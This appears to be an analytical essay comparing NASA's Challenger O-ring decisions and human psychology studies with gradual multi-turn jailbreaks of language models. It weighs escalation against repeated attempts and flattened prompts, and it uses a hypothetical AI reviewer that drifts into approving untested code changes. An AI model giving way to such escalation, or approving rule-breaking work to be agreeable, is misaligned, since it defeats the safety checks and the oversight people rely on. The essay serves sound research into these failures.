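# Gradual Escalation in Long AI Interactions as a Form of Normalized Deviance

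## What normalized deviance is, and what a machine version would have to show

Normalized deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule, where people justify each departure by the ones they accepted before. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who calls it the normalization of deviance, developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Writers on safety have since applied the idea to aviation and medicine, and some now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over a long interaction, a model sometimes accepts a series of requests that it would refuse if someone made them all at once. Whether this is the same process or only resembles it depends on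 how the process worked at NASA.

### The O-ring decisions

The part that failed was a seal in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that when gas did reach them, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded by raising the amount of damage they called acceptable.

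Vaughan found five steps that repeated from launch to launch: a signal of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged the risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), her later account of the research, Vaughan explains that the first acceptance set a numerical engineering standard. Once a flight had come back safely, that standard became a precedent for the next decision to fly with damage.

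The trouble began before the first shuttle flight, when the joint opened under load in a 1977 pressure test, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. That October, the NASA engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA kept the basic design but used larger rings and thicker shims. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, and nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next launch. In December 1982, NASA conceded in writing that it could not count on the backup ring once pressure in the motor rose. In March 1983, officials waived the requirement for a working backup.

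Events in early 1984 followed Vaughan's sequence from start to finish. Mission 41-B flew on February 3, and two of its primary rings came back burned. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, began to track the damage. Reviewers relied on Thiokol's calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches and on a laboratory test showing that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. On March 30 the top tier of the Flight Readiness Review, NASA's formal check before each launch, approved the next mission while accepting that the rings might erode again. Mission 41-C lifted off on April 6 and returned with another eroded ring. The design had ruled out any erosion, but NASA now permitted it up to a set depth, with a margin of 0.005 inches.

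Mission 51-C flew on January 24, 1985, with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Gas blew past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leakage more likely, that it might happen again on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." By the top review on February 21, eighteen pages of analysis had shrunk to a single chart. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because the exposure was short and there was a backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring in 1982. As support, it cited the 1984 review for 41-C, which had already accepted the risk.

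In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, well past the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The backup had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal launch constraint on the problem and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. He told the Commission that under the constraint, each review had to establish whether the latest damage was "within our experience base." The reviews therefore compared new damage with damage NASA had already flown with, and no longer with the original design, in which the rings stayed undamaged. A commissioner suggested that the criteria for flying had gone up as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed after checking that the question was about the joint whose primary ring had failed to seal.

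The damage worsened less steadily than the word "gradual" suggests. The burn of 1981 remained the deepest ever found on a primary ring between segments, but damage became more varied and more frequent. It became more frequent partly because of NASA's own tests. To check that the rings were in place, technicians forced air into each joint, and higher test pressures left holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could jet. When the nozzle joint was tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 12 percent of flights showed ring damage there. The figure was 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Vaughan argues that damage this frequent stopped looking like a warning.

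On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan interprets that evening as the final repetition of the same sequence, with cold as the new anomaly.

### Whether the managers knew

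According to the Rogers Commission, whose account the press adopted, NASA's managers knowingly took a risk. In this account, managers who were short of money and behind schedule overrode their engineers, broke internal rules and withheld information from their superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall Space Flight Center, summarizes the verdict a little more cautiously, as being that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

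Vaughan also started out seeing Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. Thirteen months into the work, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. "Waiving" a launch constraint had sounded to the commissioners like ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place. Feynman, one of the commissioners, had been shocked to see the words "acceptable risk" in the booster paperwork. The same words appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle components, because a 1981 procedure required engineers to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Vaughan also found that engineers and managers had worked together on the earlier decisions to accept risk. Of the 15 working engineers on the launch-eve conference call, the Commission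 had taken testimony only from the seven who opposed launching.

Schedule pressure still matters in her account. Engineers and managers had learned to treat trade-offs among cost, schedule and safety as ordinary engineering, so the pressure shaped what looked reasonable before anyone made a choice. The people who might have objected from outside saw little, because day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest tier of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

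Vaughan's conclusion that nobody violated any rules goes too far, though. NASA required that launch constraints be reported to the shuttle program's next level of management, and the Commission found that the one on the O-ring joint never was. Not every insider's standard had moved, either. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president about the "mistakenly accepted position" on the joint and warned of loss of life. That December another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the O-ring problem to be marked closed while he was still working on a fix. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Boisjoly was also the only person who objected when Vaughan sent her draft to the people in it, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

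Still, missing a reporting requirement is very different from deliberately gambling with seven lives, and her documents for the years before 1985 are hard to rebut. The evidence for the last months is less clear. Neither side disputes that people came to accept more damage, but they disagree about what those people thought they were doing.

### What a safe flight proves

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he criticized an argument he kept finding in the review records, that a risk was safe to take again because the shuttle had flown with it before and come back. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

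NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The probability of 24 safe flights was about 79 percent (0.99 to the 24th power) by the engineers' estimate and nearly 100 percent by the managers', so the safe flights gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

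Feynman also criticized how officials used the phrase "safety factor." Gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

He found a purer case in the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. Originally, engineers could certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, by which point it had already found a crack. The agency then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure,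 a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

Vaughan rejects the comparison with roulette because engineers relied on analysis between flights, not luck. But Feynman's complaint was partly about the analysis. The model that predicted the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and burns twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. People can reason carefully at each step from a starting point that nobody has examined for years.

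(None of this makes every relaxed standard a mistake. Engineers learn from experience, and sometimes the first limit really was too strict. The trouble starts when the latest exception replaces the original limit as the thing to compare against, and nobody notices the replacement.)

### From shuttles to language models

In writing about AI, the phrase can describe people or machines. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to companies that grow used to trusting unreliable models. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes him at length. Firms let a model's output trigger consequential actions, most of the time this goes well, and so they lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time." That is Feynman's point with software vendors in NASA's place. (Willison's own gloss, that organizations get away with ignoring safety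 protocols, is closer to the Commission's story than to Vaughan's.)

The other use concerns the AI's own judgement. Here the model is in the engineers' position because it applies the same rule many times, and its earlier verdicts may influence its later ones.

A turn is one message to a model and the model's reply. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output, including earlier turns. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a refusal is one instance of this. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that comes from examples in its context, with no change to its weights, the stored numbers that training sets. Models increasingly carry out work as well as answer questions, and sometimes a second model checks that work. The first model is the agent, and the second, which approves, rejects or scores the work, is the reviewer. The two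 have a shared history if the reviewer can see earlier exchanges with the agent, or its own past verdicts or notes about the agent. A fresh session is a new context with none of that history.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software, and an AI reviewer must approve every change under the rule that no untested change goes in. On Monday the reviewer approves an untested spelling correction. It then approves untested changes to a menu and the login page, and by Friday it is approving untested changes to the payment system. The requests are a gradual escalation because each departs slightly further from the rule than the last. Normalized deviance would describe the reviewer rather than the requests, and Friday's approval is not enough to establish it.

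### Five tests

The tests below are a reading of Vaughan's account with machines in mind. She offers no such list herself.

1. The judge would refuse the same thing if it came all at once. A reviewer that would have approved Friday's change in a fresh session simply has a lax standard, and its history explains nothing. At NASA the comparison has to stay hypothetical, though there is a hint of the answer. Milton Silveira, the agency's chief engineer, told the Commission that had he known in 1982 that the seal had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on a design change right away.

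2. The standard itself moves. A judge can also pass a violation by failing to see it, and NASA did some of that too. Nobody there plotted ring damage against temperature for the whole flight history, which would have shown trouble on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. That was an oversight. The erosion itself was no secret in the booster reviews, and there the change was in how much of it people would accept.

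3. The earlier acceptances cause the later ones. Deadlines or sheer repetition might wear a judge down without any help from precedent. The way to find out is to change the earlier verdicts, leave everything else alone, and see whether the later verdict changes. Historians cannot rerun 1984 with a refusal in it, so Vaughan has to argue from documents. Researchers can rerun a model's conversation as often as they like.

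4. The judge does not regard itself as breaking the rule. This is where Vaughan and the Commission part company. With a model, "regard" needs some care. Researchers can read the reasons it writes and can ask it whether an action complies with the rule, but the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict. A reviewer that writes that a change breaks the rule, and approves it anyway to be agreeable, does not meet this test, whatever else is wrong with it.

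5. The new standard persists, and it spreads beyond the case that produced it. The O-ring acceptances kept coming even as the people in the posts changed. On February 1, 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it, and foam strikes too had a long record of official acceptance. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle program's manager told reporters a few days later. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, traces both accidents to the same organizational causes, budget pressure among them, so Columbia is evidence that the habit came back, and weaker evidence that a standard for O-rings had migrated to foam. For the reviewer in the example, passing this test would take more than a bad week with one agent. Its looser standard would have to outlast the exchange that produced it and turn up in other judgements, say on who may read customer records.

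## What experiments with people show about judging small steps

Psychologists can test in a laboratory how the pace of change affects judgment, which Vaughan could not do with NASA's history. They give two groups of people the same final case to judge and vary only how quickly things got that bad. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment closest to the AI reviewer's situation, because its participants had to approve or reject someone else's work. The paper reported striking results, but Bazerman no longer stands by them.

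### Judging a jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman began by imagining an accountant who audits the same large client every year. They expected the accountant to be more likely to sign fourth-year accounts that broke the law if the client's accounts had worsened gradually than if the first three years had been clean.

To test this, they showed 76 people, mostly students, a series of photographs of a jar of pennies, each captioned with an estimate of the money in the jar. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

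The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, passing the 10 percent limit in round 4 and reaching $14 in round 11. Both groups saw identical estimates from round 11 to round 16, so any difference in their approvals had to come from the earlier rounds.

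Approvers earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. A computer checked one estimate in ten and fined the approver $5 if they had approved it and it was outside the limit. Approving a $14 estimate that was outside the limit therefore earned 56 cents, against an expected fine of 50 cents. The researchers designed these incentives to resemble those of auditors, who have a financial reason to please the companies they check.

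The gradual group approved 52 percent of the inflated estimates, and the abrupt group approved 24 percent. Three more studies changed the task or the pay.

| Study | Participants | What approvers were paid for | Approved by gradual group | Approved by abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
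| 3, with incentives | 73 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Taking part (flat fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and estimated the money in the jar themselves. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23. The small steps had apparently raised people's own estimates, but not by enough to explain their approvals. To someone who believes the jar holds $11.14, an estimate of $14 is still about 26 percent too high.

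In Study 3, Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that approvers were not noticing the change. The gradual group decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4. Participants then completed word fragments that could become either a word such as "fraud" or a harmless word. The gradual group produced fewer words about dishonesty (0.96 compared with 1.34, out of 12). Gino and Bazerman concluded that part of the effect happened outside people's awareness.

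Even taken at face value, Gino and Bazerman's results cannot show whether earlier approvals caused later ones, because the experiment varied only the estimates people saw. Someone who rejected every estimate from round 4 onward saw the same series as someone who approved them all.

Approvals in the gradual group also rose oddly in Study 1, from 26 percent in round 11 to 61 percent in round 12, although the estimate had barely changed ($14.02, then $14.01). The same rise in approvals appears in Studies 2 and 3. A dip in round 11 makes sense for the abrupt group, which had just seen a sudden increase in the estimate, but for the gradual group that round was one more step of 40 cents. Gino and Bazerman noticed the pattern and suggested that approvers were rewarding small exaggerations or had become less sensitive through repetition. Neither explanation shows why people who had watched the estimates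 climb from the start would change so much in round 12.

### Whether the paper can bear any weight

In June 2023, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post by Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) on the research blog Data Colada, began setting out what they described as evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino had co-written. The penny-jar paper is not one of the four. Harvard, where Gino was a professor, asked for retractions and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations and sued. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month, she asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

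There are separate reasons not to rely on the 2009 paper. Six of Gino's co-authors, including Bazerman, set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record where the data in her joint papers came from. According to its entry for the penny-jar studies, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four, and her co-author never had the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims." He made a similar statement there about a 2010 paper on ethical judgement that he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu, after a replication of one of its studies also failed.

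The approval rates above should not count as evidence that people judge gradual misconduct more leniently. The remaining author never had the data, so nobody can recheck them, and he has withdrawn his support. A failed replication does not prove that the effect is zero or that the data were fabricated. The design is still worth using, because researchers could run it on an AI reviewer in an afternoon and could also vary the earlier verdicts.

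### Small wrongs of one's own

Other experiments test whether people who do something slightly wrong go on to do something worse. A reviewer's position is different, since a reviewer judges an agent's conduct and gains little from it, but these experiments involve the same idea about small steps.

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reported four studies in support of the slippery-slope effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of them, in which 73 students solved math problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers later identify who had cheated. One group could earn 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per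 correct answer in the third. A third group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round.

The group whose pay rose gradually cheated at about double the rate of the others. Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh (2014) reported in the magazine article *How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* that 60 percent cheated in the final round after gradual increases and about 30 percent after an abrupt one. Gino co-wrote the article but was not an author of the study. If those figures come from the experiment with 73 students, and the groups were of similar size, the difference is about seven people.

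The group that earned $2.50 throughout also had two earlier chances to cheat, so practice alone does not explain the result. Welsh and his colleagues attribute it to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the reasoning by which people excuse acts that break their own standards. A 25-cent theft is easy to excuse, and people can then reuse the excuse for a larger one. Getting participants to think about risks and bad outcomes beforehand made their cheating less likely to escalate.

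Two years later, Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in four experiments on bribery, published as *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes a game in which players, as chief executives, could bribe a public official for an unfair advantage. Some could offer a small bribe before the large one, while others could offer only the large one. More players offered the large bribe when they could not offer a small one first.

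Both results can be right. People who cheat on a math test in 25-cent steps can find a new excuse each time, while they may prefer to go through with a large bribe once and not think about it again. Still, four experiments found the opposite of a slippery slope, and anyone who treats the slippery slope as an established law of human behavior has to explain them.

Older experiments on requests look more like a conversation with a chatbot. In *Compliance Without Pressure*, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in Palo Alto and asked a few questions about household soap. Days later they asked the women to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 53 percent of those who had answered the soap questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who got only the large request. Freedman and Fraser named this the foot-in-the-door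 technique. They proposed that people who agree to a small favor come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

Later research found a much smaller effect than the 1966 work did. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have generally put the correlation between hearing the small request first and agreeing to the large one at less than 0.2. If half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.16 means that 58 percent agree after a small request and 42 percent without one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. So the effect is probably real, but it is small and unreliable.

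### When violations become rare

Repeated judging can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants hundreds of dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces. When participants judged the ethics of proposed experiments and unethical proposals became rare, they started rejecting innocuous ones.

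Levari and his colleagues warned some participants about the effect in advance and paid some to resist it. It happened anyway.

The same habit of judgement could produce both this effect and normalized deviance, even though they seem like opposites. If people compare each case with recent ones instead of with a fixed line, a borderline case looks bad after a run of good cases and fine after a run of worsening ones. A long history could then make a reviewer either stricter or more lenient. A reviewer that had watched an agent do careful work for a month might become harder to please, and normalized deviance would be a worry mainly when the agent's work was getting worse.

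(Dots are not safety rules, of course. Nobody had written down in advance what counted as blue, whereas NASA had its original design to go back to.)

### Auditors who stay for years

Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether long relationships with clients compromise the work of real accountants like the one Gino and Bazerman imagined. Much of the American evidence favors long relationships. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found lower-quality reports in an audit firm's first two or three years with a client than in years four to eight, and no decline from the ninth year on. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraud was more likely in the first three years and no more likely after a long tenure.

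On the other side, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied the individual partners who sign the accounts of Australian companies and found that those who had been with a client for many years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that errors in published accounts took longer to be discovered when the audit firm had served the client for longer. Of all the audit findings, this one most closely resembles what happened at NASA, because an auditor who questions an old figure is also questioning their own decision to approve it the year before.

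None of these studies is an experiment. Companies in trouble change auditors more often, so new auditors may inherit worse clients. A twenty-year relationship may have lasted because the auditor and client had little to argue about.

The European Union nevertheless limits by law how long a company can keep the same auditor. Under a 2014 regulation that has applied since June 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers must generally change audit firms after ten years. Member states may allow up to twenty years if the company puts the work out to tender, or twenty-four if two firms audit it jointly. The partner in charge must step down after seven years at most.

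The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor does not yet know how the company makes its money, where mistakes turned up in earlier years, or how managers explained them. Until it learns these things, it relies more on the managers' own account, which helps a manager with something to hide. Replacing only the partner loses less of this knowledge, since the firm keeps its files and staff, but the new partner also inherits the old judgements.

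### What could be moving the judge

These studies suggest four explanations, which predict different things about a reviewer.

One explanation is that people's reference point moves. Gino and Bazerman take from the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick the idea that people judge new conduct against past conduct, so anything close to what was acceptable last time is acceptable now. The dot experiments are the best support for something like this. They also suggest that seeing the earlier cases may be enough to move the reference point. If so, a reviewer that had only read an agent's history would drift about as far as one that had approved every step.

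Consistency with one's own past approvals would work differently. Freedman and Fraser's explanation depends on what the person has already agreed to, so a reviewer that inherited someone else's verdicts should drift less than one that gave those verdicts itself. This consistency effect is the closest fit to Vaughan's account, but the foot-in-the-door research suggests it is modest in people.

People may also just fail to notice small steps. Vision research shows that people often miss gradual changes, and Gino and Bazerman proposed that ethical judgement has the same weakness. Their evidence was the decision times and the word fragments, which are no more reliable than the rest of the paper. If inattention is the cause, putting the first case next to the latest one should correct it. Inattention would also fail the second of the five tests, because the judge's standard has not moved.

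Loyalty and financial dependence are tied to a particular person or firm. A loyal auditor would accept a figure from an old client, perhaps knowing that it breaks the rules, but question the same figure from a new one. Submitting identical work under a stranger's name would test an AI reviewer for similar favoritism.

A long audit can involve all four at once, so the tenure studies cannot separate them. An experiment could separate them by changing one thing at a time, whether the earlier cases, the verdicts on them, the judge who gave those verdicts, or the name on the work.

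## Whether gradual steps matter, or only more attempts and more text

Most experiments on gradual escalation in language models have changed several things at once, although such experiments can change one at a time. They come from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers noticed early on that jailbreaks succeed more often over several turns than in one. But a conversation that escalates gradually is also longer than a single request and offers more chances for a jailbreak to succeed. Either difference could raise the success rate without changing the model's standard for what to refuse.

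### Four ways to get Friday's approval

Consider again the AI reviewer that ends up approving untested changes to the payment system on Friday.

The gradual order may have shifted the reviewer's judgement, because each approval made the next departure look small. In that case, the reviewer would have refused on Friday if its history had contained refusals instead of approvals. Of the four explanations, only this one would count as normalized deviance.

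Alternatively, the agent may have succeeded because it asked often enough. A model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request one time and approve the same request the next. An agent that keeps submitting the payment change may get it approved on the eighth try, even though the reviewer's standard hasn't changed. This would be like NASA convening ten review boards and launching as soon as one approved. Such inconsistency would be a serious flaw in a reviewer, but it would fail the second test (the standard itself moves) and the third (earlier acceptances cause later ones).

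Length alone might also weaken a rule, since the rule becomes a smaller share of what the model is reading. A week of chat about office furniture would then weaken the rule as much as a week of exceptions. This explanation also fails the third test, because the reviewer's decisions earlier in the week would make no difference.

Finally, the agent could split a forbidden change into pieces that the rule allows. The reviewer then applies its standard correctly to each piece but still lets the whole change through. This resembles NASA's failure to plot ring damage against temperature. Nobody knowingly accepted a departure from the standard, so this case fails the second test.

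### What ten tries can do

Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request 12 percent of the time. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all ten is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28 percent, so the chance that it complies at least once is about 72 percent. An experimenter who compared one direct request with ten attempts spread over a conversation could therefore find compliance rates of 12 and 72 percent even if the model's judgement did not shift during the conversation.

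Independence is a strong assumption, though, and 72 percent is the most that ten fresh sessions could achieve. They would reach it only if every request were equally easy. If the model always gave way on 12 percent of the requests and never on the others, the average would still be 12 percent, but ten tries would succeed on only 12 percent of the requests. If it gave way 48 percent of the time on a quarter of the requests and never on the rest, the average would again be 12 percent, and ten tries would succeed on about 25 percent.

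### Direct, repeated and gradual requests

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking four models for the same forbidden things: once outright, repeatedly in one conversation, and at the end of a conversation that started harmlessly and escalated. The table adds a calculation of how often independent tries would succeed if each had the model's success rate for a single outright request.

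| Model | Asked directly | Asked repeatedly | Gradual escalation | Two independent tries (calculated) | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 68% | >99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 10% | 40% |

On all four models, gradual escalation helped attackers a great deal and repetition barely helped. Li and colleagues conclude that how an attacker organizes a conversation matters more than its length or the number of requests.

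The repeated requests are not a neutral control, however, because after the first refusal, the context for each new attempt contains all the earlier refusals of the same request. If models treat their earlier verdicts as precedents, this history should make them stricter. The figures fit that explanation, since every rate for repeated requests is lower than even two independent attempts would produce. But they also fit another explanation, that requests that fail once may mostly be requests that always fail. Either way, the comparison is between a history of refusals and a history of cooperation, and both could contribute to the gap between 18 and 71 percent on GPT-4o.

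A better control would give the model the direct request in ten fresh sessions. The last column shows the most this control could achieve, which is uncomfortably close to what gradual escalation achieved. Escalation beat that maximum only on Llama-3.3-70B, by four points.

This does not prove that escalation is just resampling. Real requests differ in difficulty, so ten fresh sessions would probably fall well short of the ceiling. Li and colleagues also describe a gradual conversation as building up to the final request, which differs from making that request ten times. But the current comparison cannot rule out resampling, and someone would have to run the fresh sessions to find out.

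The evidence looks better for the first test, which is that the judge would refuse the same thing if it came all at once. GPT-4o complied with 71 percent of requests after escalation and 12 percent when asked directly. So for at least 59 percent of the requests, it refused the direct version and accepted the gradual one. This meets the first test, provided the refusals were consistent and not due to chance.

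### Whether the order matters

If small steps shift a model's standard, a conversation that steadily rises in severity should get the model to comply more often than one with the same number of turns in some other order. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models. Before the final request, the conversation either rose steadily in severity, stayed mild, or mixed mild and severe requests.

| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Mixed |
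|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues describe the rising order as the strongest on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied with one of the alternatives. It clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3. On Gemma-2-9B it was well ahead of the mild conversations but only six points ahead of the mixed ones. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2 percent, as it would be with 50 requests per cell. If there were 50, the rising order's lead over the mild conversations on ChatGLM amounts to four requests.

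With the two Vicuna models, a conversation that never escalated worked just as well as one that did, while a mixed order failed most of the time. A cooperative history may have been enough for these models, as long as nothing in it was severe enough to provoke an early refusal. Both escalating and consistently mild conversations provide such a history. That would still be an effect of precedent, but it would resemble Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiment, which also had no intermediate steps, more than the O-ring case.

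Li and colleagues also varied how evenly the conversations escalated. Average success across the models ranged from 71 to 90 percent, depending on the pace. Even steps had the highest average, but no single pace was best on every model. Uneven conversations did not do consistently worse, as they should have if success depended entirely on each step being too small to notice.

None of this settles the third test. A rising conversation and a mixed one differ in what the user asked as well as in how the model answered, so a difference in the outcome could come from either. A clean experiment would edit only the model's replies, turning acceptances into refusals, and leave the user's messages alone. (Experiments that fill a model's context with accepted examples come closer to this.)

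### The same conversation in a single message

If gradual change works by letting a judge get used to each step, removing the steps should remove the effect. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 537 conversations that had already got past a model's safeguards with single messages containing all the user's turns, and found that most of the effect remained in the single messages.

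On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, and the three single-message formats succeeded between 68.2 and 85.8 percent of the time. Across four models, the single-message formats ranged from 7.8 points below the original conversations to 14.3 points above them. All three formats did worse than the original conversations on Llama-3 70B and better on Mistral 7B.

The paper's headline figures are higher because it counts a success whenever any of the three formats worked, so they again reflect the effect of more attempts. On Llama-3 70B, the original conversations succeeded 67.0 percent of the time, and no single format exceeded 63.1 percent. Counting a success in any of the three formats raised their rate to 70.6 percent, which made them appear to beat the original conversations.

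The same figures show that real attempts are far from independent. At the rates Ha and colleagues measured on Llama-3 70B, at least one of three independent tries would have succeeded 94 percent of the time. The actual figure was 70.6 percent, which means that a conversation that failed in one format usually failed in the others too. Ten fresh sessions with GPT-4o might fall short of 72 percent for the same reason.

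Flattening the conversations into single messages also preserved the attacks' success rate better than it preserved how harmful the replies were. Ha and colleagues scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted any score of at least 0.25 as a success. The share of GPT-4o-mini's replies that scored 1 fell from 31.7 percent in the original conversations to between 15.6 and 22.9 percent in the single messages.

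How this bears on the first test depends on what "all at once" means. The payment change could arrive on its own on Friday, or the whole week's changes could arrive in one batch. Models mostly refused Li and colleagues' direct requests, which are like the payment change on its own, but mostly accepted the flattened conversations, which are like the batch. So the accompanying material seems to matter a good deal, and its arrival in separate turns much less. The equivalent at NASA would be to show the engineers of 1977 the entire damage record up to 1985 and ask them to approve it in one sitting. Silveira's testimony about the backup seal suggests that people would not have approved it.

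A precedent can form within a single reply, so a flattened conversation does not refute the third test outright, even though a model that receives everything in one message has not accepted anything yet. A model writes its reply piece by piece, and what it has written becomes part of the context for the next piece. If it deals with the milder parts first, its own answers to them are already in the context when it comes to the worst part.

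### Several turns without escalation

An interaction can also grow longer while the request stays the same, as when an agent receives a harmful task at the outset and works on it over several turns. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal both ways on AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful tasks for models that can use tools such as email or databases.

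Refusal rates in a single exchange and over several turns differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points across eight models. Four models refused more often in a single exchange and four over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for almost half of the total difference, because it refused 7.5 percent of the tasks in a single exchange and 31.6 percent over several turns. Without it, the average difference is 3.8 points.

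These results count against the idea that several turns are enough to weaken refusal. They provide little evidence about gradual escalation, because nothing escalated. Extra turns also give a model more chances to stop, and Rodríguez and colleagues counted any run that ended in a refusal as a refusal. They warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since the prompts and available tools differed between the two versions. The runs were not necessarily long, either. One that they print in full took six turns, far fewer than a reviewer and an agent would exchange over a month of working together.

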